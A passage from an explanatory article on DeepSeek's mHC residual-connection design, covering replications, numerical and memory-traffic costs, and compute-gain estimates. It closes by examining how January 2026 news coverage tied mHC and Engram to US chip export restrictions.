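| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
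| MATH | Competition math | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

mHC beats the ordinary model on all eight tests and HC on seven. Yet HC also beats the ordinary model on all eight, despite its loss surge. A simple average of the scores is 53.1 for the ordinary model, 56.7 for HC and 57.6 for mHC, so about four fifths of the improvement was already there in ByteDance's design. What DeepSeek added was mainly stability, which matters most in runs that are too expensive to repeat.

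These runs are small by DeepSeek's standards. Based on the weights used per token and the number of tokens, V3's main training run took roughly 500 times as much computing as the 27-billion-parameter test. Xie and colleagues write that "in-house large-scale training experiments" also support their conclusion, but they give no model size, loss or benchmark score. Outsiders therefore couldn't check from the paper whether mHC works at the size of DeepSeek's main models, where the extra time, memory and communication the wider stream needs also matter most.

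Other researchers reproduced the basic contrast on much smaller models than DeepSeek's. Yang and Gao (2026), in *mHC-lite*, trained models of up to 0.36 billion parameters. HC clearly beat the ordinary residual connection in the two smaller sizes. That advantage disappeared in the largest, 24-layer model, where HC's final loss on one dataset was 3.244, compared with 3.237 for the ordinary model and 3.191 for mHC. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, saw HC's error signal explode in a model with 0.75 billion parameters, while mHC's stayed small and steady. ByteDance's smooth runs are the exception so far, and none of these papers explains why.

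### What twenty rounds leave undone

Sinkhorn-Knopp converges slowly on some matrices. Yang and Gao give a 3×3 example in which some entries are about ten trillion times smaller than others. After 20 rounds, its columns sum to roughly 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6 instead of 1. Ratios this large can arise easily because exponentiating turns a difference of 30 between two raw numbers into a ratio of about ten trillion. In the mHC models that Yang and Gao trained, 27.9% of the matrices entering the algorithm had a ratio at least that large.

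Yang and Gao also questioned how DeepSeek had measured the gain. DeepSeek averaged over all the tokens in a text, which can hide large errors in individual tokens' matrices. Yang and Gao looked at each token separately and found that a single matrix's column sums could be off by as much as 100%. In *KromHC*, Zhou, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the average error instead and got a much smaller figure.

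| Measured by | Model | Column sums after all layers (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 27B, 30 layers | Largest gain about 1.6, averaged over tokens |
| Yang and Gao | 0.36B, 24 layers | Off by up to 220% for individual tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.75B, 28 layers | Up to 3.6 in outlying cases |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.19B, 12 layers | Off by about 5% on average |

The figures are compatible if column sums are close to 1 for most tokens but not for a minority. Yang and Gao found this pattern in single matrices, although the typical value drifted when they multiplied the matrices of all layers together. The three outside groups also tested their own versions of mHC on small models, so their error rates may not apply to DeepSeek's.

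Two of the groups proposed ways to satisfy the constraint exactly. Yang and Gao's mHC-lite uses the fact that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Four streams have 24 possible orders, so the model computes 24 positive weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average the 24 permutation matrices. This avoids repeated division, but the number of permutations grows rapidly with the number of streams, reaching 40,320 for eight. KromHC builds the 4×4 matrix from two 2×2 matrices, each a blend of "leave in place" and "swap". It needs about half as many extra weights as mHC but rules out many matrices that mHC could use.

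Exactness has brought little measurable benefit so far. Yang and Gao tested six combinations of model size and dataset. mHC-lite had the lower training loss in three and mHC in the other three, and the gap never exceeded 0.02. The error signal was slightly smaller and steadier with mHC-lite. In their larger model, Zhou and colleagues measured losses of 2.964 for mHC, 2.966 for KromHC and 2.971 for the ordinary residual connection. Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks*, replaced Sinkhorn-Knopp with an exact calculation in an image-recognition model with eight streams. This lowered the loss only slightly, which they attributed to both methods already keeping training stable.

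The leak could still matter in very deep models. Yang and Gao measured worse errors with 24 layers than with six, and DeepSeek's V3 has 61. But a gain of 2 or 3 is far below 3,000, and mHC's training did not break down in any of these experiments.

### Streams that barely mix

A more serious criticism is that the constraint may suppress the mixing it was meant to make safe. In the two-stream example above, the doubly stochastic matrix reduced the difference between the streams from 2 to 1.6 in one step and to almost nothing after 30 steps. A model can keep different information in each stream only by mixing them very little.

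Liu and colleagues found signs of this in trained models. In the 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters, the largest entry in each row of mHC's mixing matrices was typically between 0.9 and 1 and nearly always on the diagonal, so each stream took almost nothing from the others. mHC-lite and KromHC behaved the same way.

Their alternative allows negative entries but still requires the rows and columns to sum to 1 and the norm to be exactly 1. With three or more streams, such a matrix can recombine the differences between streams without shrinking them, and signals still can't grow out of control. Liu and colleagues trained models based on three published designs on 15 to 30 billion tokens and tested them on eight benchmarks. They also tested a version with four streams and no mixing. They list only its individual benchmark scores, so its averages below are calculated from those.

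| Design | Ordinary | Four streams, no mixing | mHC | Spectral-sphere version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.75B | 46.1 | 46.6 | 46.1 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 48.9 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.7 |

The spectral-sphere version scores best each time. mHC and the version without mixing score practically the same, so mHC's mixing matrices contributed nothing measurable in these models. DeepSeek found that mixing matters most in HC, which lacks the constraint, but its paper has no equivalent test for mHC. Some of mHC's improvement at 27 billion parameters may therefore come from having four streams with learned reading and writing.

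The models are so small that they all score about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would achieve. Differences of half a point could easily be chance, and mHC's average lead over the ordinary model is at most that, compared with 4.5 points in DeepSeek's much larger test on other benchmarks. The lack of mixing could partly reflect the starting point, since Liu and colleagues began training with matrices that left the streams almost untouched. But the spectral-sphere version started from the same point and moved away from it in the same amount of training.

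Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) reached a similar diagnosis in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*. They found that after an early phase of training, the streams often mix very little. Most of the signal then gathers in one dominant stream, so a model with several streams behaves much like one with a single stream. They traced this to the streams being interchangeable at the start of training. Making the streams differ from each other at the start reduced the dominance and improved several variants of mHC.

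Later work has built on DeepSeek's constraint. *xHC* (2026), a July paper about expanding hyper-connections, credits it with making four streams practical in large models, and DeepSeek used mHC in V4. The choice of constraint remains open, and in November *cmHC* (2026) proposed another way to balance the mixing.

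## What mHC costs and what it saves

A model with mHC takes longer to get through its training text than the same model without it, but learns more from that text. Whether mHC counts as efficiency research therefore depends on the definition of efficiency. Latent attention and 8-bit arithmetic reduce the resources needed to run or train a given model. mHC slightly increases them, and saves resources only because a developer can reach the same quality with a smaller model or less text. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka makes a similar distinction among the new components of Kimi K3, a 2026 model from Moonshot. Raschka calls all of them efficiency tweaks except a redesigned residual connection, and likens that one to mHC.

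### The cost of four streams

Arithmetic accounts for very little of mHC's overhead. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* that mHC adds 0.6% to the training arithmetic of a model with 28 billion weights. Nearly all the remaining overhead comes from storing and moving data.

Let C be the width of a stream, the number of numbers it holds for one token (2,560 in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model). At each of the two steps in a layer, an ordinary residual connection reads the stream and the output of F from memory (2C numbers) and writes back their sum (C numbers). With *n* streams, a straightforward version of HC reads about (5*n* + 1)C numbers and writes (3*n* + 1)C. For four streams, that is 21C read and 13C written, a total of 34C compared with 3C for an ordinary residual connection.

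By a rough calculation, HC's extra memory traffic alone would slow the forward pass of the 27-billion-parameter model by 13% on an H800 if none of it overlapped with arithmetic. The model has 60 steps and stores each number in two bytes, so HC moves about 10.4 megabytes per token in the forward pass, compared with 0.9 for an ordinary model. Moving the extra data takes 2.8 microseconds at the chip's full memory bandwidth. The arithmetic for the same token takes about 21.5 microseconds at the speed DeepSeek measured for V3.

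HC also needs more memory capacity, because the chips must keep the intermediate results of every step until the backward pass. It needs more interconnect bandwidth too, because each group of chips in a pipeline must send four streams to the next group instead of one, which increases this traffic fourfold.

### DeepSeek's repairs

Xie and colleagues reduced the memory traffic by fusing kernels, the small programs that run on a chip. If separate kernels mix the streams, spread out the output of F and add the two results, each kernel writes its results to memory and the next one reads them back. DeepSeek's version does all three steps in one kernel, so the intermediate results never leave the chip.

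| Operation | HC reads | HC writes | mHC reads | mHC writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the 24 weights | 4C | almost none | 4C | almost none |
| Combine the streams into an input for F | 4C | C | 4C | C |
| Mix the streams and add the output of F | 13C | 12C | 5C | 4C |
| Total | 21C | 13C | 13C | 5C |

Total traffic falls from 34C to 18C, still six times that of an ordinary residual connection. In the H800 calculation above, the slowdown falls from 13% to about 6%.

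Other changes speed up the calculation of the weights. The model scales the four streams to a standard size and multiplies them by a table of learned numbers. Dividing by their size after the multiplication instead of before it gives the same answer, and lets the chip measure the size and multiply in a single pass over the data. The 20 Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds run inside one kernel. They involve only 16 numbers per token, so they need hardly any memory traffic.

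To save memory capacity, DeepSeek recomputes values instead of storing them. The backward pass needs 6C numbers from each step: the four streams, the input that the read weights produce from them, and a normalized copy of that input. For 60 steps this makes 360C per token. DeepSeek keeps the streams only at the start of each block of consecutive steps, and during the backward pass it recalculates the rest one block at a time. If a block has *b* steps, the memory needed is

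4C × 60/*b* + 6C × *b*

Longer blocks shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The minimum lies near *b* = √(4 × 60/6), or about 6.3. Blocks of six steps need 40C + 36C = 76C, roughly a fifth of the original amount. DeepSeek also stores the output of F at every step, which takes another 60C. The recalculation then takes little computing, because the chips never have to repeat the attention or the experts' work.

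In practice, DeepSeek matches each block to the layers that one pipeline group holds, because a block that crossed a boundary would need data from other chips. This has little downside because the groups are already close to the size the formula gives. For a model as deep as V3, that size is nine steps, and each of V3's 16 groups held seven or eight.

The remaining traffic is between groups, and DeepSeek hides it by extending DualPipe, its schedule for computing while data is in transit. The kernel that merges the streams after the feed-forward network now runs in a high-priority queue, so it doesn't hold up communication. DeepSeek also stopped using attention kernels that occupy the chip for long stretches, so urgent work can now interrupt the attention computation. Each group has its own copy of the streams it started from, so it can begin recalculating without waiting for data from other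 groups.

### The remaining 6.7%

Xie and colleagues report that, after these repairs, mHC with four streams adds 6.7% to training time. The figure comes from in-house training of large models, but they name neither the model nor the chips. A machine with slower links or faster arithmetic would give a different percentage.

Readers have also disagreed about what the 6.7% refers to. Yang and Gao took it as the overhead relative to HC, which would make mHC even slower relative to an ordinary model. *DeepSeek-V4* suggests that the baseline is an ordinary model, since it introduces mHC's costs by comparing it with conventional residual connections. It also defines the percentage only as a share of the main phase of the pipeline, when each chip works on one forward and one backward piece at once, so the effect on a whole training run could be a little larger or smaller.

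Outsiders couldn't reproduce the measurement at first because DeepSeek had not released its kernels when Yang and Gao wrote in January 2026. In their own, simpler implementations, mHC-lite trained faster than HC. They note that the speed they measured for mHC may be lower than what DeepSeek's kernels achieve.

The overhead could probably be lower. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek had calculated by September that any version with four streams must move at least 10C numbers per step, while the kernels in V4 moved 20C. (The count is 2C higher than in the table because it includes a normalization that ordinary models need too.) The waste came from reading the streams twice, once to calculate the read weights and again to apply them. In the newer version, each step uses the read weights calculated at the previous step, so one pass is enough. DeepSeek found almost no loss of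 quality. It uses the faster kernel only to run the finished model and kept the old ones for pre-training.

### Converting a lower loss into compute

With the extra time, DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model finished with a training loss 0.021 lower than an ordinary model's. To weigh the added time against this improvement, one can ask how much more computing the ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. DeepSeek's paper doesn't give this compute-equivalent gain, but one can estimate it with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of training text.

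The best-known such formula is the Chinchilla law of 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart, found that the published constants fitted them badly, and calculated new ones:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The first term is a floor that no amount of training can get below. For DeepSeek's run, with 4.14 billion weights in use per token and 262 billion tokens, the calculation goes as follows:

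1. The term for the weights is 482.01/(4.14 billion)^0.3478 = 0.218.
2. The term for the text is 2085.43/(262 billion)^0.3658 = 0.139.
3. The ordinary model's loss should therefore be 0.357 above the floor.
4. mHC lowers this by 0.021, to 0.336.
5. Suppose that the ordinary model gets *k* times as many weights and *k* times as much text. To reach 0.336, it needs 0.218/*k*^0.3478 + 0.139/*k*^0.3658 = 0.336, which gives *k* = 1.19.
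6. Training compute is proportional to weights times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.19 × 1.19, or about 1.41.

A model with mHC does as well as an ordinary one trained with about 1.4 times the compute. Training with mHC takes 6.7% longer, which reduces the gain to about 1.3 times.

This estimate depends on several assumptions. The Chinchilla models were dense, so they used all their weights for every token. Counting only the active weights of an MoE model probably understates its size, and counting all 27 billion raises the gain to 1.6. The ordinary model would need 1.34 times the compute if it used all the extra for more weights, or 1.57 times if it used it all for more text. The constants were fitted to other text, split into tokens differently, and both differences affect the loss. The 0.021 figure comes from a single run of each design.

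### Compute figures from other laboratories

In March 2026, Moonshot published *Attention Residuals*, which describes a competing design where each layer draws on the outputs of earlier layers through learned weights instead of receiving their plain sum. A version that groups the layers into about eight blocks matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times the compute.

Moonshot also trained models with mHC, or possibly Yang and Gao's mHC-lite (the label is ambiguous), at five sizes. It gave only their losses, which were 0.019 to 0.026 below the ordinary models' and about the same as those of its own block version. Its curve for ordinary models makes it possible to convert them:

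loss = 1.891 × compute^−0.057

Compute is measured here in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. On this curve, the five mHC models showed gains of 1.21 to 1.29 times, averaging 1.25. Moonshot chose the training settings to suit the ordinary models, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to mHC.

Qin and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, provide the most direct measurement of how much compute mHC saves. They trained MoE models of about 2 to 17 billion weights in several designs, fitted a curve to each design's results, and used the curves to estimate how much more compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. For mHC, the average was 1.30 times as much. In their model with 18 billion weights, mHC lowered the loss from 1.799 to 1.776, almost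 exactly the improvement DeepSeek reported. The figure for their own design was 1.58 times, so they had a reason to show that mHC could be beaten, but no reason to exaggerate its advantage over an ordinary model.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain in compute | After 6.7% more time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 27B run, constants from Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek's 27B run, curve from *Attention Residuals* | 1.29 | 1.20 |
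| Moonshot's five mHC runs, same curve | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Runs by Qin and colleagues | 1.30 | 1.22 |

The second row extrapolates Moonshot's curve well past the largest run it is based on, and the last column assumes DeepSeek's overhead applies to everyone. Even so, the four results are closer together than one might expect. Such conversions can depend heavily on the assumed curve. For a related design, *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) converts the same set of losses into gains of 1.15 to 1.4 times on a steep curve and 1.5 to 2.6 times on a shallow one.

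One large replication gives reason for caution about this whole family of methods. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) tested many recent design changes under identical training settings. With 1.2 billion weights, HC averaged 46.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary model, and with 3 billion its training broke down. The researchers did not test mHC, whose constraint is meant to prevent such breakdowns. Moonshot's attention residuals did even worse than HC, although both Moonshot and Qin and colleagues found clear gains from them. The researchers did not tune the settings for any of the new designs, which may explain much of the difference. But a laboratory can't assume a gain of 1.2 or 1.3 from mHC without adjusting its training.

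### What the experiments cost

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active weight and token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For the 27-billion-parameter model that makes

6 × 4.14 billion × 262 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOPs

At the speed DeepSeek measured for V3, this would take an H800 about 4,700 hours. The same calculation for the other published runs gives:

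| Model | Runs | H800-hours per run | H800-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 3 (ordinary, HC, mHC) | 4,700 | 14,100 |
| 9B | 2 (ordinary, mHC) | 750 | 1,500 |
| 3B | 2 (ordinary, mHC) | 100 | 200 |
| 3B, long run | 2 (ordinary, mHC) | 2,800 | 5,600 |

The total is about 21,000 chip-hours, or some $43,000 at the $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. That is less than 1% of the cost of training V3, and the cluster of 2,048 chips could have done the work in half a day. Small models usually use chips less efficiently than large ones, so the real figure may be two or three times higher. The estimate also leaves out failed attempts, the tests of HC's components and the in-house runs at larger scale. Still, a shortage of chips is unlikely to have been much of an obstacle to the published experiments.

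### The balance by resource

mHC saves arithmetic. If the gains above hold for large models, a laboratory with 2,048 chips could train as if it had between 2,400 and 2,700. That would be welcome at DeepSeek, where regulations limited the size of the cluster, but just as welcome at a company with unlimited access to chips and a fixed budget.

mHC pays for this with the other three resources, including the one that Nvidia had cut in the H800. An engineer who wanted to spare slow links would not choose a design that quadruples the traffic between pipeline groups. With V3's dimensions, handing over one token would take 1.43 microseconds instead of 0.36 at InfiniBand's practical speed. Sending the same token to its experts takes about 2.9 microseconds over a group's four layers, so mHC adds noticeably to a network that was already the bottleneck.

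The export rules had not slowed InfiniBand, however. In V3's layout, each layer's experts fill eight whole machines, so the next pipeline group has to be in other machines and the streams travel to it over InfiniBand. The link that Nvidia slowed in the H800 was NVLink, which connects chips inside a machine. mHC does not reduce the traffic on that link and adds little to it.

The H20 suits mHC better than the H800 does, because it has slower arithmetic, faster memory and full-speed links. In the calculation used above for the H800, the extra memory traffic would slow the forward pass by less than 1% on an H20, because the arithmetic takes so much longer. But DeepSeek's paper doesn't connect mHC with the H20, which is a poor chip for training.

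Memory traffic matters more once a model is in use, and two other developers have chosen designs that need less of it than mHC. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that also has four streams but no mixing matrix, which the team left out to reduce memory traffic during text generation. Moonshot puts the traffic of its block design at 5.5C per step and that of mHC at 34C. The 34C figure is for unfused kernels, so 18C is the fairer comparison, but that is still more than three times as much as Moonshot's design.

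## January 2026: how the press linked mHC to the chip restrictions

In DeepSeek's measurements, models with mHC took slightly longer to train and performed better. Many of the news reports that followed in January 2026 instead said that mHC made AI cheaper to train and that Chinese engineers had developed it because they couldn't freely buy Nvidia's chips.

### What the outlets reported

The Malaysian newspaper The Star published Bloomberg's report on 2 January as *DeepSeek touts new training method as China pushes AI efficiency*. The report presented the paper as an example of the Chinese industry's effort to compete "despite a lack of free access to Nvidia Corp chips". Further down, Bloomberg wrote that US restrictions "have forced researchers to pursue unconventional methods and architectures", but cited no source. The claim was about Chinese startups in general, though readers of a report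 about mHC would naturally take mHC to be one of those methods.

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, focused more on money. Its first report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek kicks off 2026 with paper signalling push to train bigger models* (2026), described mHC as part of DeepSeek's push to make its models cost-effective as it competes with American rivals that have more funding and computing power. The newspaper also saw a sign of growing openness among Chinese AI companies.

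The newspaper returned to the subject on 15 January, in an article that The Star republished as *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release as technical papers*. In it, Zhang Ruiwang, a systems architect in Beijing's internet industry, said DeepSeek wanted to prove that "AI infrastructure innovation would drive efficiency". The newspaper paraphrased him as saying that this work came when politics and problems in domestic production were limiting China's supply of advanced chips. Zhang was commenting from outside DeepSeek, and his remark is more about the timing of the work than its cause.

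Two analysts spoke to Business Insider on 2 January for *China's DeepSeek kicked off 2026 with a new AI training method* (2026). Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research called mHC a "striking breakthrough" that could yield much higher performance for a slight increase in cost, and said DeepSeek could once again "bypass compute bottlenecks". Lian Jye Su of Omdia, another research firm, expected rival laboratories to develop their own versions, and Alibaba and Moonshot later developed related designs.

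The technology advisory firm Constellation Research made the most explicit causal argument. In *DeepSeek's paper latest evidence AI muscle head era coming to end* (2026), it argued that the US had deprived China of Nvidia's best chips and that China had turned to efficient training and open-source models as a result. It contrasted this with an American industry that, in its view, solved every problem by adding more chips.

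Some coverage left out chips. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek develops mHC AI architecture to boost model performance* (2026), published on 1 January, explained residual connections and the mathematical constraint without mentioning Nvidia or export rules. It also gave the overhead as 6.27% instead of 6.7% and reported that mHC beat hyper-connections on all eight benchmarks, although mHC lost on the MATH test.

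Between them, the outlets made three claims that need different evidence:

- mHC makes training more efficient.
- Chinese laboratories have a particular need for efficiency.
- The chip restrictions led DeepSeek to this design.

Bloomberg and several later outlets moved from the claim that DeepSeek was short of chips and had published an efficient method to the claim that the shortage had produced the method. They did not note that the first claim can be true without the second.

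### The claim about computing and energy

Bloomberg credited DeepSeek's engineers with a framework for "reducing the computational and energy demands" of training, but they did not claim this in their paper. The word "energy" occurs there only in a phrase about "signal energy", which refers to the strength of the values passing between layers. The engineers reported that mHC increased training time by 6.7% and called the overhead negligible.

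Other outlets repeated the claim within days. Invezz's *DeepSeek reveals efficient AI training method as China tries beat chip curbs* dropped the attribution and stated the lower energy consumption as fact. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Unveils New AI Development Method in Research Paper* (2026) attributed it to the paper's authors. By 5 January, KrASIA's *DeepSeek outlines new AI training method* had shortened it to "energy efficiency". None of the three articles gave a figure for the energy saved, and neither did DeepSeek's paper.

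MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East made a related mistake in *DeepSeek Signals Next AI Model Direction With New Training Research*. It wrote that DeepSeek had added the manifold constraint to limit computing and memory use, and it credited the stable training to infrastructure improvements. The constraint actually stabilizes training and adds a little computation. DeepSeek's software changes save memory, but they offset only part of the extra memory the four streams use.

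PYMNTS, a payments-industry outlet, came closer in *DeepSeek Takes a Shot at AI Cost Structure*. It wrote that performance could improve without a proportional rise in training costs, and noted that DeepSeek had disclosed no specific savings. But it attributed the saving to stability, arguing that developers of large models waste computing on failed and restarted runs and that DeepSeek's method would prevent this.

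DeepSeek's experiments don't support this argument, because the unstable model used ByteDance's hyper-connections. The ordinary model trained smoothly, and the engineers described mHC's error signal as comparable to the ordinary model's. A laboratory that already uses ordinary residual connections would therefore gain no stability by switching to mHC. DeepSeek had little waste of this kind to remove, since it wrote in the V3 report that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during that model's training.

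Still, mHC is efficient if one holds the quality of the model fixed instead of its size. Applied to V3's main training run, the estimated net gains in compute of 1.18 to 1.32 times give the following:

| Training run | Chip-hours, millions | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| V3 as DeepSeek trained it | 2.66 | V3's |
| The same model and text, with mHC | 2.84 | Better than V3's |
| A smaller model and less text, with mHC | 2.0 to 2.3 | About the same as V3's |

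The run in the last row would take 15% to 24% fewer chip-hours than V3 did and use roughly that much less electricity. So Bloomberg's description could be true of a developer who used mHC to train a smaller model. But this estimate relies on gains measured in models far smaller than V3, and DeepSeek's engineers never calculated it themselves. They kept model size and the amount of training text the same and reported a lower loss.

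Sun's summary, a little more cost for much more performance, matches the paper's measurements. Between them, Bloomberg and Business Insider reported that weekend that mHC makes training both cheaper and slightly more expensive, but neither explained that the answer depends on what is held constant.

### Who needs efficiency

The claim that DeepSeek needs efficiency has better support. Its engineers wrote in 2025 that policy and regulation had limited the V3 cluster to about two thousand chips. Business Insider also cited a June 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, on the delay of DeepSeek's next reasoning model, R2. According to that report, Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance, and a shortage of advanced chips complicated the launch.

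The South China Morning Post's comparison of DeepSeek with its American rivals combines two disadvantages, less money and less access to chips. A change in the US rules would change DeepSeek's behavior if it economizes because it can't buy chips, but if it economizes because it has less money, it would continue even if the US lifted every restriction. The newspaper's description of mHC as a way to be cost-effective fits either explanation.

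American companies also had reasons to get more out of each chip, though DeepSeek's were probably stronger. Constellation Research listed several reasons why the whole industry would have to become more efficient, including investors' doubts about the debt behind new data centers and local opposition to higher electricity bills. The South China Morning Post article in The Star pointed out that AI developers everywhere faced a shortage of memory chips.

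### Whether the restrictions produced mHC

Bloomberg implied a causal link between the restrictions and mHC. Invezz came close to asserting one, presenting the research as showing how hardware constraints are shaping AI development and describing China in its headline as trying to beat the chip curbs.

DeepSeek's paper doesn't directly support the link to the chip restrictions, and it names no Nvidia chip or export rule. It addresses the instability of hyper-connections and the memory traffic they cause. These are partly hardware problems, but the extra traffic comes from having four streams, and DeepSeek could have avoided it by keeping one. The V3 engineers, by contrast, had slow links in the machine before they designed anything.

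DeepSeek's engineers openly tied some of V3's design choices to the H800's slowed links. If an export rule had shaped mHC in a similar way, one might expect a similar passage in the mHC paper. The lack of one is only moderate evidence that no rule did, because a company under scrutiny in Washington has reason to be discreet about its hardware.

The history of the idea also makes it unlikely that the restrictions were the only cause. mHC repairs a design from ByteDance, which wanted to make deep layers more useful. ByteDance is Chinese too, so the origin of its design doesn't rule out an influence from the controls. But DeepSeek's engineers also cite LAuReL and DeepCrossAttention, two 2025 designs in which Google researchers replaced the plain residual connection with a learned one. They did this even though Google makes its own AI processors and faces no American limit on how many it can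 use.

A weaker version of the press account could still be right. A company that can't add chips may put more effort into designs that lower the loss for a given amount of arithmetic, and mHC is such a design. On this view, the restrictions influenced how much architecture research DeepSeek did, while the engineers' interests and ByteDance's results determined what they found. The January coverage can't confirm or rule this out. Testing it would require comparing many laboratories with and without easy access to chips.

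### Engram, a better example

DeepSeek's next paper fits the press account better. In mid-January, researchers from DeepSeek and Peking University, again including Liang, described a component called Engram that lets a model store part of its knowledge outside the AI chip. Their paper, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), names the limited capacity of the chips' fast memory as a common constraint on model size.

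Engram starts from the observation that language models waste computing on familiar phrases. A model has no table in which to look up such a phrase, so it has to work out the meaning afresh each time. The researchers reproduce an example from an earlier study, in which a model processed the words "Diana, Princess of Wales". After the first two layers, the model's internal values for the last word represented Wales the country. They didn't represent Diana until the sixth layer.

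Engram adds a large table of learned numbers that the model can consult instead. In the main experiments, it works as follows:

1. For each token, the software takes the phrases formed by the last two and the last three tokens. It ignores differences such as capital letters.
2. It runs each phrase through eight hash functions, fixed calculations that turn any input into a number. The 16 results are addresses in the table, and the model fetches the row at each address.
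3. The model compares the fetched rows with what it has computed about the text so far, and calculates a gate between 0 and 1. A low value suppresses rows that don't fit the context.
4. It multiplies the rows by the gate, processes them slightly and adds them to the residual stream.

For example, at the end of "the Milky Way", the model looks up "milky way" and "the milky way". The gate is necessary because different phrases can share an address and one phrase can have several meanings. Engram also builds directly on mHC. The experiments use mHC with four streams, each with its own gate for the same table.

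The amount of arithmetic doesn't depend on the size of the table, because the model always fetches the same number of rows. To test whether such a table is a good use of weights, Cheng and colleagues took an MoE model, removed 17 of the 72 experts that each layer's router could choose from, and put the freed weights into a table. They also trained a third model with a table more than three times as large. All three models used 3.8 billion weights per token and trained on 262 billion tokens.

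| | Experts only | With Engram | With a larger Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights, billion | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
| Weights in the table, billion | 0 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| Loss on test text | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MATH (competition math) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

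The lookup table raised the reasoning score more than the trivia score. The researchers attribute this to the early layers no longer having to reconstruct familiar phrases, which leaves more of the model's depth for harder work. They found that the fifth layer of the Engram model resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it. The table does seem to store the facts. When the researchers switched it off in the finished model, the trivia score fell to 29% of its former value, while the score on one reading test fell only to 93%.

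Engram is relevant to scarce hardware because its table can be stored outside the AI chip. At two bytes per weight, a table of 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of two and a half H800s. Engram's addresses depend only on the text, so a machine can calculate them in advance and fetch the rows from its ordinary memory while the AI chip is still processing earlier layers. Experts can't be fetched in advance in the same way, because a router chooses them based on values that the model has only just computed.

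Cheng and colleagues tested this on an H800 by attaching a table of 100 billion weights, kept entirely in ordinary memory, to each of two small models. The 4-billion-weight model slowed by 1.9%, from 9,032 tokens a second to 8,858, and the 8-billion-weight model slowed by 2.8%. Neither model had experts, whose traffic would have complicated the measurement, so the result could differ for a model like V3.

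This saving applies to running a finished model. During training, Cheng and colleagues still divide the table among the AI chips and send rows between them, so a bigger table requires more chips and more data sent between them. Engram therefore gets around the limits of chip memory only after training, although the South China Morning Post described it as a training technique that does so. A company that couldn't buy enough chips to train a large model would still have that problem.

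Engram, which DeepSeek published two weeks after mHC, uses less high-bandwidth memory, which the US had restricted since December 2024, whereas mHC uses more. Engram is therefore a better example of a DeepSeek design that responds to scarce hardware.

The match isn't exact, however. The memory rule mainly hurt Chinese companies that make their own AI chips, and Nvidia's chips for China had at least as much memory as the H100. Cheng and colleagues don't mention export controls, and the worldwide memory shortage gave every developer a similar motive. They also cite SCONE, a 2025 method that Google researchers had already used to move a table of short phrases out of the AI chip's memory. Engram is consistent with the idea that export controls shape DeepSeek's designs, but researchers also invent such methods without those controls.

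### The forecast of R2

Much of the coverage treated mHC as a preview of R2. Bloomberg reported that observers expected the model around the Spring Festival, which fell on 17 February, and noted that DeepSeek's papers had foreshadowed major releases before. The forecast became more definite as others repeated it, and TMTPost wrote on 4 January that DeepSeek itself had given the date. Two days later, Gülen (2026) linked mHC to R2 in its title, *DeepSeek introduces Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for R2*, but the article said only that mHC could serve as R2's framework.

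TMTPost's attribution was almost certainly wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East noted that DeepSeek had not announced a schedule. In mid-January, DeepSeek declined to comment when the South China Morning Post asked about a Lunar New Year release.

DeepSeek did not release R2 in February. It released V4 on 24 April, nearly ten weeks after the festival. Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) dates the official version of the larger V4 model to 13 August. In the April announcement, DeepSeek (2026) asked readers to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company.

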